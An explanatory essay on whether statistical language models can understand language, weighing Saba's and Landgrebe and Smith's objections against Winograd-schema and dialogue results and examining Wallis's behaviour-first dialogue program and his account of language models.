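Forty million sentences of fifteen words each come to 600 million words, a small fraction of what developers use to train a large model. But no collection of text contains 40 million sentences about things that do or don't fit into other things, and English has a huge number of other patterns. If a learner had to see each variation, Saba would be right.

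He assumes that it does because data-driven methods have no hierarchy of types. Without the category "container", a program that counts exact sentences would treat a bag, a suitcase and a briefcase as unrelated until its data covered each of them. But a neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and training gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways. People pack, carry and lose both bags and suitcases, so what the network learns about one affects its predictions about the other.

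Similarity of this kind is looser than a real hierarchy. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) tested how plausible models rated simple events, such as a kid liking marmalade, when they were described in more general or more specific words. Systems built on language models, including RoBERTa from 2019, gave inconsistent ratings across levels of generality. A program with an explicit hierarchy could apply one rule to everything under "container". These networks lacked such a hierarchy, as Saba said, but he was wrong to infer that they could not generalise without one.

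### The scores on Winograd schemas

The trophy sentence is a Winograd schema, a pronoun puzzle that seems to require background knowledge. In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such puzzles as an alternative to the Turing test. He named it after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocated it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

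A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. The rules exclude sentences that give the answer away, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also exclude describing a racecar as going "fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so any clue other than the changed word misleads as often as it helps. Good schemas are hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

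In the only competition, in 2016, six systems tried 60 similar pronoun problems, mostly from published writing, and the best scored 58%. Kocijan and colleagues also collected later results on the standard set of 273 sentences, where guessing scores 50%:

| Year | System | Extra training on pronoun puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules plus knowledge searches | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small purpose-built language models | No | 63.7% |
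| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

People scored between 90% and 96% on this and similar collections in all but one of the studies that Kocijan and colleagues list. The language models without extra training are the most relevant to Saba's prediction. The small models of 2018 compared the two replacements for the pronoun, the method that Saba had said would not scale. Larger language models then raised the score from 64% to 88% in two years without training on such puzzles. This is good evidence for the narrow scaling claim on this task.

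Systems closer to what Saba wanted did worse because nobody had a way to supply the missing text automatically. One reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when a person analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software did the analysis.

The human scores also count against Saba's standard of success. He holds that a speaker has exactly one thought in mind and that understanding means recovering it exactly. But people sometimes misunderstand. For example, Davis once read in an article that a novelist had found letters from the nineteenth-century writer George Meredith to "his great-great-grandmother". Davis took "his" to mean Meredith's until he read further and saw that this was almost impossible. People can get by while making such mistakes a few per cent of the time because they can notice them later or ask.

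### Whether the models took shortcuts

Vid Kocijan and colleagues do not think the scores show common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. The natural language researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

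Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 schema sentences could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. But these sentences cannot explain the high scores. GPT-3 scored 88.3%, or about 241 correct answers. Even if those included all 37 easy sentences, it solved about 204 of the other 236, or 86%.

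Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a broader case, attributing models' strong results to lax scoring, remaining flaws in the puzzles, and knowledge that leaked in from large training sets. When they corrected for these, performance dropped significantly. The original schemas had been on the web since about 2011, so they might have been in a model's training data. However, the experiments covered models with extra training on the task, so they are weaker evidence about GPT-3. Another warning sign was that systems of the time often chose the right referent but could not pick out the correct explanation for it.

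These criticisms weaken the case that a high score shows common sense, but they don't make Saba's prediction correct. He said that no statistical method could resolve such pronouns without an impossible number of examples, and a statistical shortcut is still a statistical method. Kocijan and colleagues admit to a related mistake, which was to assume that a machine would need common sense for the task because people seem to use it.

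### Harder puzzles

WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 puzzles written by crowdworkers, was meant to be harder. Its makers filtered out many puzzles that a simple classifier could solve, but some poor ones remained. In one, readers must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square after reading about "round tables" and "square tablecloths". People score 94%. Porada reports a 2022 estimate, extrapolated from DeepMind's Gopher models, that a model of that kind would need at least 2 quadrillion parameters to match the human score. According to HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a model with 269 billion parameters, over 7,000 times fewer, has scored 96.1%.

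The estimate was for size alone, while the smaller model had extra training on the task. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, given only five worked examples, scored 87.5% and 88.5%. So the first model to outperform people on WinoGrande supports the broad claim more than the narrow one.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed faulty questions from the original schemas, leaving 195. Of the models they tested in early 2025, the best made three mistakes and the worst made 39. Most of the models failed a question about a person who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", answering that "it" was the pen. Pens are normally full of ink, so the models seem to have followed that association instead of the story, much as critics of the test had feared. But such mistakes were rare by then in the best models, whose accuracy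 was above the usual human figure.

SimpleBench goes beyond pronouns, with 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trap in the wording. According to Epoch AI, the questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. Nine people averaged 83.7%. On SimpleBench's own leaderboard, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the AI site Tabbit reports 86.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The 42-point gap between o1-preview and the human average has closed, though nine people are too few to show that the model has overtaken people in general.

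All of these tests offer a choice of answers, which makes them easier than conversation. A Winograd schema mentions both possible referents of its pronoun, whereas "I went to the hospital but they sent me home" doesn't mention the people "they" refers to. Kocijan and colleagues recommend free-form questions or a live interview instead, although both are much harder to score.

### Is dialogue too variable to model?

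Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith made a more ambitious argument about whole conversations. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they claim that a machine must master human dialogue to have general intelligence, and that no machine can. They describe three "insurmountable hurdles": no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, no sample could be large enough to cover its variety, and the words alone do not contain the interpretations speakers give them. The third is close to Saba's point about missing text.

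The mathematical premise concerns the Markov property, which a process has if the probability of its next step depends only on its present state, as in a board game where only the current square and the dice matter. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation in which Mary's seventh remark makes sense only in light of the third round. The remark also reminds Jack of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, so his reply surprises her. They call such utterances erratic and compare them to radioactive decay. In the standard models of random processes, such as those used for share prices, each step is independent of the past. Landgrebe and Smith argue that neural networks do well on repetitive data such as road traffic or electricity use, and that dialogue is not repetitive.

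A language model doesn't need the Markov property in this form. If the conversation is within the model's length limit, its input in the seventh round still includes the third. The model has no access to Jack's memory, but neither does Mary, and she can still ask what made him think of that. She only has to respond suitably to his remark, not predict it. The comparison with radioactive decay also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Nobody can say when a particular atom will decay, but physicists model the probabilities very accurately, and a language model likewise assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. Dialogue is also far more orderly than decay, since a question makes an answer likely.

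The point about variety is more serious. A trained model can fail badly on data unlike its training data, and Landgrebe and Smith think dialogue varies as much as human culture does. No sample will ever cover all that variety. But a learner can manage without full coverage if new conversations mostly combine familiar parts in new ways. Whether they do is an empirical question, which Landgrebe and Smith do not settle with their mathematics. Their argument works only if Saba's assumption about separate variations also holds for whole conversations.

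They also rejected the data that companies were collecting, arguing that recordings from Siri and Alexa capture people talking to machines and are therefore "of zero utility" for learning human dialogue. The recordings have some use, because they show how people rephrase a request after a failure. But people who have learned that a smart speaker accepts only commands will give it commands, so most of the recordings reflect the limits of the device. Several more years of Echo recordings would have contained more of the same. This is a good reason to doubt the scaling claim for that kind of data, but it does not apply to text that people have written for each other.

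### What became of the argument about dialogue

In 2019, existing systems seemed to support Landgrebe and Smith's view. Chatbots gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a score, seemed hopeless because no machine could score a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith expected useful systems for narrow jobs, such as booking a haircut, but they called it "magical thinking" to believe that wider ability would emerge with enough storage and computing power.

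Developers soon learned to score conversations by collecting people's ratings of replies and training a second model to predict the ratings of new ones. Language models, developed without a new branch of mathematics, now keep track of long written conversations on almost any subject, and judges in written Turing tests have mistaken them for people.

Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their position. Smith told the University at Buffalo, in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take "a revolution in mathematics" more significant than the invention of calculus. According to its publisher, the second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the same core argument and applies it to ChatGPT. They also ask why talking to a bank's computer by phone is still so unsatisfactory,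 though the bank may be using a pipeline assistant.

Landgrebe and Smith always set a higher standard for dialogue than good written chat. The machine has to respond to faces, gestures and pauses, and the person must not have to make any special effort because it is a machine. They also think meeting this standard requires real intentions and a life history. By that standard, a fluent chatbot does not refute their conclusion.

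A failed prediction counts against the argument for it, but does not always show which part of the argument is wrong. The error in Saba's argument is easy to find: it assumes that learners must see each variation separately. Landgrebe and Smith's claims about erratic utterances and insufficient data were supposed to rule out coherent written conversation as well as spoken conversation. Machines may still turn out to be incapable of face-to-face conversation, but only for a reason that does not also rule out written chat.

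## Language as behaviour, and a dialogue program built on that view

Saba, Landgrebe and Smith all assume that a listener has to recover something the words leave out, such as the speaker's full thought. Wallis starts instead from what the listener does next. In his view, people first learn behaviours that fit with other people's, and only later learn to use words as names for things. If Wallis is right, a machine has to learn how to take part in activities, and decoding sentences is at best a small part of that. This view leaves open how much data the learning would take, so it counts against the scaling claim only if the data lack these behaviours or the training method cannot pick them up.

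### Builders, speech acts and robots

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a community whose whole language consists of builders' calls. When the bricklayer shouts "slab!", a child brings a slab, and when he shouts "block!", the child brings a block. Adults train the child much as people train a dog to fetch. Wittgenstein called such a system a language game and regarded it as a complete language.

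In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, a paper mainly about language models, Wallis (2026) argues that the child needs to know very little to play this game. It must be able to tell the two sounds apart, and it must have learned from handling bricks which things fit its hands. Training then connects each sound to a way of carrying something. The bricklayer uses "slab" as the name of a kind of object, but the child can do its job before it has any idea of kinds of object.

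Wallis compares the child to a telescope with a light sensor that turns on a lamp when the first star of the evening appears. A person who knows some astronomy can conclude from the lamp that Venus is up, but the device only responds to light falling on its sensor. Similarly, after many towers made of three blocks and a pyramid, the child may pick up the pyramid before anyone calls for it. The child may only remember what usually comes next, though the bricklayer would naturally conclude that it knows what he is building.

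The story makes it plausible that two people can coordinate through speech when only one of them uses words as names. But unlike ordinary conversation, the builders' language has no way to mention yesterday's slab, deny that a slab is cracked, or ask why the tower fell. Wallis accepts that adults think about the world as a collection of things, and that this is the more powerful way to think. He holds that children acquire this way of thinking by learning to use words, so they cannot rely on it when they begin to learn.

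J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of the 1950s, drew attention to what people do by speaking, such as promising, apologising or betting. Wallis and Edmonds (2017), in *Interruptions as Speech Acts*, complain that people who take up Austin's idea often reduce the action to informing someone, which again treats language as a means of transmitting messages. In their example, a patient asks a doctor to confirm that a treatment won't stop the couple having children. The doctor says nothing for 3.2 seconds. "It will?" asks the patient, and the doctor says yes. The patient could not have found the meaning of that silence in a dictionary, but understood it because an answer was due and did not come.

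Rodney Brooks's robots showed that a machine can act sensibly without a model of the world. Earlier robots sensed their surroundings, built a model, made a plan and only then moved. From the late 1980s Brooks connected sensing to movement much more directly, in separate units called behaviours. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, the best-known example, has one behaviour for cleaning a dirty spot and another for charging its battery, and neither requires a theory of dirt or batteries. The hard part is choosing which behaviour to run. In Ronald Arkin's robots, a separate layer makes that choice by reasoning with symbols and goals, so behaviour-based robotics does not show that machines can do without goals altogether. Its successes have been in movement, and Wallis extends them to conversation by analogy.

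### The three fates of a turn

Conversation analysis describes how people talk, which such a machine would have to match. The linguist Paul Seedhouse summarised decades of its findings as three possible outcomes for a turn in conversation: it goes unnoticed, the listener accounts for it, or the speaker risks sanction. In *Mind Reading at Work*, Wallis (2021) welcomes this summary as close to an algorithm.

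Sanction usually starts gently. If a customer asks for "one sixth class stamp", the shopkeeper will probably say "Sorry?" The customer then says "six first class stamps", and the shopkeeper assumes the first request was a slip of the tongue. After this repair, the sale goes on. People become rude or walk away only when repairs keep failing.

Listeners' expectations about the next turn rest on norms, which people can break. Wallis (2023), in *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, compares these norms to the custom of buying rounds in a pub. Someone who buys drinks for friends expects them to do the same later. Nobody notices when they do, but if one of them doesn't, the others look for an explanation, such as his having to leave early, and resent him if they can't find one.

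Listeners will work hard to explain a puzzling reply. In an example from the linguists Suzanne Eggins and Diana Slade, one person asks what is floating in the wine and another answers, "There aren't any other solutions." Most readers soon think of an explanation, perhaps that the cork would not come out and somebody pushed it into the bottle.

Chatbots of the 1990s often said things that needed explaining. In 1997 a judge in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, asked the eventual winner how its morning had been. It replied, "Oh well, that's a pity!" The judge apologised and asked what was a pity, and the program accepted the apology. Soon the judge reported feeling compelled to insult it. Wallis (2021) points out in *Introducing the Talk Markup Language (TalkML)* that the judge had earlier said something the program could not handle. The judge explained that remark and the conversation continued,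 but the program had no way to explain its own remarks.

Engineers of that period knew how to make a program give an expected reply, and a program can easily refuse to go on. They didn't know how to make it account for an odd turn. Wallis argues that a rough method would be enough, because people correct wrong guesses. He says this works only if the user keeps treating the machine as a partner in the conversation and the machine notices the correction.

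Enactivism is the view that perceiving and thinking are ways of acting in the world. Some of its defenders, including Shaun Gallagher, hold that people perceive intentions directly instead of inferring them, which would explain how they account for each other's behaviour so quickly. Someone who looks up at a helicopter sees at most half of it but perceives a whole one. In the same way, Wallis suggests, a passer-by who sees a man at a bus stop sees a man catching a bus. The perception may be wrong, since the man could be sheltering from the rain, but it takes no deliberate thought. This is weak evidence that people perceive intentions directly, however, because a brain could do a great deal of inference without the person noticing.

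### A hungry child and some geography homework

For many years Wallis has tested ideas about dialogue on a conversation from Mann's *Dialogue games* (1988). A child says, "I'm hungry." The mother asks whether the child did a good job of the geography homework. The child says yes and asks what there is to eat, but the mother wants to read the homework and then asks for the capital of Brazil. The child says Rio de Janeiro, corrects it to Brasilia, and asks, "Can I eat now?" The mother promises something later and asks for the capital of Venezuela. The child correctly answers Caracas and asks about food again, and the mother finally offers cereal.

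The mother does not mention food until the eleventh of the seventeen turns. A program that judged relevance by comparing topics would find nothing in common between hunger and geography, so it would have to treat her first question, about geography homework, as a change of subject. But the child and any reader understand it as a reply meaning that homework comes before food. Wallis proposes replacing the question with a remark by the mother that she rode her new bike thirty-five kilometres that day. This would baffle the child, although cycling has about as little to do with hunger as geography homework does. Matching topics therefore cannot explain why only the question makes sense as a reply.

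The argument is evidence against topic matching but not against learning from examples, since parents presumably respond to hungry children with questions about homework more often than with news about bicycle rides. Mann also invented the conversation, calling it a "simple synthetic example", so it isn't evidence of how often real conversations work like this.

### Reasoning about minds, recognising goals, or meshing

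One explanation is that the child reasons about the mother's mind, concluding that she thinks the homework may not be finished, wants it done, controls the food, and is therefore making the food depend on the homework. James Allen's TRAINS project built a dialogue system on this kind of reasoning in the 1990s, and Wallis considers the approach extremely costly.

*Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a working spoken system that represents its own and the user's beliefs, goals and intentions as logical formulas. In the sample conversation, a user asks whether there are any Covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that the user probably wants a vaccination, gives the route to a centre, and looks for anything that could stop the plan from working. It asks the centre whether vaccine is available, and asks the user's age because eligibility depends on it. If the user asks why it needs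 to know, Eva can explain, because it has stored the plan that led to the question. If it puts the probability of the inferred intention below 0.6, it checks with the user first.

Eva runs in real time, although many researchers had thought the logic of intention too complex for a dialogue system. Preparing it takes a lot of work, because before Eva can reason about vaccinations, someone has to describe the relevant actions, conditions and rules in a formal language. One sample conversation also isn't enough to tell how often Eva reasons correctly.

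The child may instead, with less reasoning, simply recognise a familiar goal. The mother wants the homework done, and children know that kind of situation well enough not to work it out from first principles. Mann's own theory, which he had proposed by the time of his 1979 report *Dialogue Games*, is close to this. A dialogue game is a conventional type of exchange in which each side has certain goals. According to Mann, someone who starts a game must be pursuing its purpose, must believe that both sides can achieve their goals, and must have the right to start it. The purpose must not already be achieved, and the other person must be willing to play. A mother, unlike her child, has the right to start a quiz about capital cities before dinner. Once the child recognises the quiz, the question about Brazil makes sense without any connection to food.

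Wallis now prefers a third explanation, which he calls meshing. Two people's behaviours mesh when each person's action prompts the other's next one, like the teeth of two gears. The child remembers a time when saying "I'm hungry" led to the offer of an apple, then to "Sure", and then to eating the apple, so the child says it again. This time the mother's response does not fit, and the child keeps trying other things, such as answering her question, until food appears. The child needs to feel hungry, but does not need to represent the hunger as a goal or think about what the mother wants.

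Wallis gives a similar account of a sheep that heads for an open gate. In his account, the sheep's movement triggers the sheepdog to cut it off, and the sight of the approaching dog triggers the sheep to return to the flock. On this view, neither animal has to represent what the other wants, whereas on the usual interpretation the dog sees that the sheep wants to escape.

All three explanations fit Mann's conversation, so it is not evidence for one over the others. Meshing assumes the least but leaves the most unexplained. Wallis says that when behaviours fail to mesh, the child tries others, but he does not explain how the child chooses an answer about homework over crying or opening the fridge. In the paper on TalkML, he also used the bicycle remark to show that the listener tries to work out what the mother intended. This is a problem for him because meshing was supposed to make that unnecessary.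 He could answer that people do reason about intentions when the quick mechanism fails, using the language they have already learned. But listeners would then be thinking about other minds in the cases where a turn is hardest to account for.

### How the program works

Wallis developed his algorithm as an engineer, before he read the enactivists. He wanted to avoid two common faults. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, responded to each remark separately and could not commit to anything, while form-filling telephone systems over-committed to one form. Researchers had already designed robot-control programs, known as BDI (belief, desire and intention) programs, that follow a plan while checking for reasons to drop it. To use such a program for dialogue, Wallis needed a way to discover what the caller wanted.

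He called his solution a cheap trick. People rarely say things at random, so a caller who says something that doesn't help with the current task is probably trying to do another one. There is also no point in recognising a wish that the system has no means of satisfying. It is therefore enough to search the tasks that the system can do. Each task is a form with slots and prompts, like a pipeline assistant's, plus a label for the goal, such as "book a flight". The program then repeats these steps:

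1. Wait until the caller stops talking or a time limit passes.
2. Check whether the utterance fills at least one slot in the current form or does something else that the form allows for.
3. If it does, play the next prompt from that form.
4. If it doesn't, search the other forms for one that can use the utterance. If there is one, say "Oh, you want to" followed by its goal label, and switch to that form.
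5. If no form can use it, say "Um..." and switch to a form for finding out what the caller wants.

Suppose the library contains forms for flights, hotels and taxis. A caller says, "I want to fly to London next Tuesday." The flight form stores LHR, the code for Heathrow, as the destination and Tuesday's date as the departure date. The slot for the departure airport is still empty, so the program asks where the caller is flying from.

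The caller says, "The Waldorf Hotel." No rule in the flight form can turn this into an airport or anything else the form needs, so the program tries the utterance on the other forms. The hotel form has a slot for the name of a hotel, and "Waldorf" fits. The program says that the caller wants to book a room at the Waldorf and switches to the hotel form. A designer could instead have it ask to finish the flight booking first. Either way, the program makes a reasonable guess about what the caller wants without representing the caller's mind.

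The program then asks how many nights the caller will stay, and the caller says, "Cheese burger." The hotel, flight and taxi forms have no slot for food, so the program says "Um..." and asks what the caller would like to do. A hotel receptionist might guess that the caller was hungry and mention room service. The program could make that guess only if someone had written a form for it.

The check can miss a change of subject, because the program looks for another task only when an utterance does not fit the current one. If a caller who is now thinking about hotels says "somewhere in London" while the flight form is still open, the program may accept London as the flight's destination.

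Wallis's pizza example shows how much this simple method can do. A caller opens with "Pepperoni, peppers, no olives" and never mentions pizza. The ingredients fit the slots of the pizza form, so the program can reply that the caller wants to order a pizza. If the caller had said "absolutely no olives", the extra word could trigger a second form that checks for allergies, and the program would ask whether olive oil is all right. If the caller finds this question strange, the program can use the goal label to explain that it was checking for allergies. Asking does little harm if the caller has no allergy.

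### TalkML and the impolite caller

Wallis designed TalkML, a scripting language, to make such programs easier to write. It is an alternative to VoiceXML, the industry standard for automated telephone calls. A VoiceXML designer can specify what happens if the caller says nothing or says something unexpected. TalkML has default responses for both cases, based on what people do.

If the caller is silent, the program acts as though the line has gone dead and says "Hello?" A caller who is still there will feel obliged to answer, perhaps with "one minute". The program does not need to understand this answer, since waiting a little longer is nearly always the right response.

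If the caller says something unexpected, the program first compares it with the trigger phrases of all the other tasks. If a caller interrupts a knock-knock joke with "bye", for example, the program switches to saying goodbye. If nothing matches, the program moves towards sanction. Wallis demonstrates this with a caller who keeps offering a banana to an automated greeting service. The program apologises for not understanding, explains that its purpose is to say hello, thanks the caller for using the service, says goodbye, and hangs up. It needs only a short description of the service's purpose to do this.

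Wallis took the idea of a polite refusal from trials in which a person secretly played the machine. The service gave directions around a university campus, and one of the researchers phoned to book a table for two. The woman playing the machine replied, "You have called the University of Melbourne. How can I help?" She refused without apologising and hinted that the call might soon be over.

Wallis believes that nobody who behaved like the banana caller would blame the machine for hanging up. He is probably right, but the program cannot tell an unreasonable caller from a reasonable one whose words the speech recogniser got wrong. It would also hang up on a caller with an unfamiliar accent, who would have good reason to complain.

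### Why Wallis removed the goals

Goals were central to Wallis's work until at least 2021. That year, in the paper with the pizza example, he wrote that people think about their actions in terms of goals, and that goals are therefore inherent in how they use language. By 2022 he had concluded that his program did not need them.

Wallis had noticed that the program chose forms without using the goal labels. When the caller mentioned the Waldorf, the program selected the hotel form because one of its slots matched. It used the label "book a room" only afterwards, to tell the caller what it was doing. Without the labels, the program would make the same choices but could not explain them. In terms of meshing, a taxi form fits the behaviour of a caller who acts like someone booking a taxi, and the program does not have to represent what the caller wants. Wallis came to suspect that people might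 understand each other in the same way, and that they use talk of goals mainly to explain themselves.

The observation about the program is correct, but it gives little support to the theory about people. The program makes the same choices with or without the labels, so its performance cannot show whether meshing is a better explanation than recognising goals. The program can do without goals because its designer used them to write it. Wallis advises designers to decide which slots belong together by asking what users are trying to achieve. The hotel form has slots for a name, a date and a number of nights because its designer knew what people want when they book a room.

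A learning system would have to get this grouping from something other than a designer. It might learn from its data that hotel names, dates and numbers of nights tend to occur together, and so form something like a hotel task. If so, the behaviour-first view and the scaling claim are compatible. Wallis's program is hand-written, so it can't be used to test whether this happens.

### The telephone pilot

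Wallis reports only one experiment on users' satisfaction with these ideas, a small telephone pilot that he and two colleagues first described in 2014. Students phoned an automated service to get a staff member's number. Two versions of the service gave the same information, but one also talked about what it was doing to help. The researchers made all of these efforts fail to keep the information equal. They also fixed the success rate for both versions at one scenario in five.

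The students rated the service on a standard six-scale questionnaire. The version that talked about its efforts did better, and Wallis reports that the difference was statistically significant. Wallis and Edmonds later called the results "(unbelievably) good".

The results warrant caution. Wallis does not state how many students took part, and he admits that "no sensible person" would design an experiment with such a small sample. The pilot was meant to test the equipment before a larger study, and its questionnaire came from research on graphical interfaces, not on speech. Wallis also misinterprets the statistics. Significance at the 95% level means that if the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance at most one time in twenty. He takes it to mean that a repeat with new students would give a different result only one time in twenty. The questionnaire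 had six scales, and if the scales were independent, the probability of at least one such chance difference would be about 26%. Wallis said that he did not intend to run the trial again and would move on to others with a wider range of people.

If the result is real, it supports the limited but useful point that people mind failure less when the system seems to have tried. That fits the idea that a speaker has to account for a disappointing answer. But the pilot did not compare Wallis's search through forms with another way of choosing what to say, so it provides no evidence about meshing. The pilot also shows why task success and conversational competence need separate measurements, since people preferred the version that sounded more helpful even though both versions were equally useless.

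### Reading a chat room

Wallis relied on transcripts to study casual conversation. For the 2022 paper, he read the log of an online chat room for adults, looking for stretches of talk in which the participants' behaviours mesh, which he calls multi-agent trajectories. The room had about 100 users, and about half never said anything.

He first guessed that "hi" would bring a greeting in return. About 20 people tried it or something similar, and most got no reply. One waited a while, typed "thanks for the no hello", and left. Another said that baseball was their favourite sport. A regular called User22 answered that hers was sleeping, and the exchange ended there. A newcomer had more success with "37 m wv", meaning a 37-year-old man from West Virginia. User22 asked which part, he said Beckley, and she told him that her father lived in Clay. He had nothing to say about Clay, so the conversation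 ended.

Wallis describes these as behaviours that people try out and drop when nobody else's behaviour meshes with them. In his account, User22 had a behaviour for talking about West Virginia and hoped for a pleasant chat about shared memories or acquaintances. He also found two lovers who kept several topics going at once, though on the telephone they would have had to discuss them one at a time. One of them responded to a joke and to news of a sick aunt in the same turn, with "lol" and "oh no", and the other could easily tell which reply went with which message.

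The evidence for this account is Wallis's own sense, as a speaker of English, of what each remark was doing. Conversation analysts defend this use of intuition. They regard the researcher as a member of the community under study, whose everyday understanding is part of the data. Readers can also check each claim against their own understanding. Wallis compares the method to observing a few sparrows to learn what a sparrow is. The researcher wants to identify a kind of event, and carefully examining a few examples may be enough.

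The method can correct mistakes, as it did when the greetings went unanswered. It also works well for showing that something happens at all, such as two lovers keeping separate topics going at once. But User22's hope for shared memories is a guess about her state of mind that nothing in the transcript could confirm. Wallis did not have other readers mark the trajectories independently, so there is no measure of how far they would agree. The transcripts fit equally well with the rival explanation that User22 wanted to talk about West Virginia and gave up when the newcomer did not share that goal.

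### Coverage and casual talk

The most obvious objection to the program is that somebody has to write all the forms. Poor coverage has always been a problem for hand-written systems, and it is one reason researchers turned to data. Wallis replies that people have a sense of what they can fairly expect. A caller to a travel agent is unlikely to bring up quantum physics, and one who did would owe the agent an explanation. A designer therefore has to cover only what callers can reasonably ask for, and the program may politely refuse the rest. To find out what that includes, designers can have skilled people play the machine and study how they handle difficult callers, then add their strategies to the library.

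This reply works for topics that clearly lie outside the service, but it is less convincing for the many ways users can ask for something the service does offer. Cohen and Galescu point out that slot-based systems have great difficulty when a user answers "What time do you want the reservation?" with "not before 11am". The user is on topic but has not given a time. In Wallis's program, a slot that accepts only times would stay empty, and the program might search for a different task. A designer can write a rule for this answer, and then another for "whenever my wife lands" or "the same as last time". Politely refusing any of these answers would be unfair, so the appeal to fairness does not excuse the designer from handling them.

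Wallis and Edmonds admit that their implementation is lacking "in many, many ways". In the paper on TalkML, Wallis leaves it to researchers with more resources to find out whether the mechanism is enough.

Casual conversation is a more serious gap, because it has no fixed list of tasks. Wallis suggests filling the library with personal episodes instead of general rules. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson tried to give computers scripts for common situations, such as a visit to a restaurant, but matching each story to the right script proved very difficult. Wallis thinks one vivid memory might work in place of a script. If someone once forgot their wallet and washed dishes to pay for a meal, seeing dirty dishes and feeling a similar embarrassment could remind them of it, and they would then know what to offer.

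A system that learned in this way would need very few examples of each situation, which is almost the opposite of the scaling claim. But it would still have to pick the relevant memory from thousands of others. Embarrassment and dirty dishes also occur together when guests arrive early at an untidy house, and offering to wash up in return for a meal would not help then. This is a different form of the matching problem that troubled Schank. Wallis wrote in 2022 that implementing the proposal was "beyond us at the moment", and he turned to a tool for writing interactive stories in the meantime.

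## What the behaviour-first view implies about language models

If written text records how one person's behaviour prompts another's, a model trained to predict text might learn those behaviours, and the behaviour-first view would then support scaling. Wallis has moved in this direction. In the 2022 paper, he wrote that an average two-year-old still held a more engaging conversation than a computer. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and by 2024 he was trying to explain why it might be "doing something useful".

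### Text as a record of practices

*LLMs and the Human Condition* (Wallis, 2024) bases its explanation on practices, which are recognisable sequences of activities shared by a community, such as buying stamps or checking homework. Wallis suggests that people learn practices by copying each other and remember each as having a beginning, middle and end. Someone who recognises the beginning can predict the end and play their part without asking why the other person is playing theirs. In Mann's example, the hungry child starts the practice of getting something to eat, but the mother's question about geography fits the practice of checking homework. The child has to decide whether to switch. According to Wallis, that decision depends on things like the mother's power over the child, and hardly at all on grammar or the meanings of words.

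He then proposes that most writing describes practices. People write about patting cats, and about cats catching mice and knocking things off window sills, because this is how cats enter human activities. A language model given "I'm hungry" selects the practice of a mother feeding a child and adapts it to the rest of the prompt. If the prompt mentions that the child likes cereal, an offer of cereal is a likely next line, and the model can produce it without reasoning that cereal is food and that food ends hunger.

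This would explain how predicting text can produce sensible replies, but Wallis offers no experiment and no estimate of how much text describes practices. He also overstates the contrast between knowing practices and knowing about things. He says a model does not understand that a cat has four legs and fur, but current models correctly answer questions about both, so they seem to learn facts about cats as well as what people do with them.

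The philosopher Christoph Durt gives a similar explanation in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. He distinguishes context, the wider setting in which people use language, from co-text, the surrounding words. A model has only co-text, but this compensates "remarkably well" for the missing context because the patterns in it come from human use. Durt does not think this amounts to understanding.

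A description of a practice can also leave out much of what people say and do. A novelist who sends a character out for stamps will probably skip the exchange at the counter, but a chat log contains every word the participants wrote. Wallis's hypothesis is therefore more plausible for written conversation, where the text is the behaviour, than for activities that people only write about.

### Tokens that stand for activities

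By October 2026 Wallis was making the stronger claim that language models do language without understanding it and have no symbol grounding problem. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott states the usual worry that a text-only model defines symbols using other symbols.

Wallis starts from a robot version of Wittgenstein's child, which can carry blocks and pyramids to a bricklayer. Each time the robot carries something, it stores a token, B for carrying a block or P for a pyramid. After a few towers, its memory reads B B B P B B B P. If the robot considers only the latest token, it can predict that B will be followed by B two-thirds of the time and by P one-third of the time. If it considers the last three, it finds that P always follows B B B, so it can fetch the pyramid unasked. B records something the robot has just done rather than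 naming a kind of object, so nobody needs to connect the token to the world afterwards.

Wallis proposes that language models do the same thing with representations of practices. But the robot's B is grounded because it came from the robot's own carrying. A language model's tokens are pieces of words that people wrote, and the model learns "slab" without carrying anything. Wallis himself says that an activity needs an embodied agent that can act in an environment. By that standard, a model trained on text has only a record of people's activities, so Trott's worry remains.

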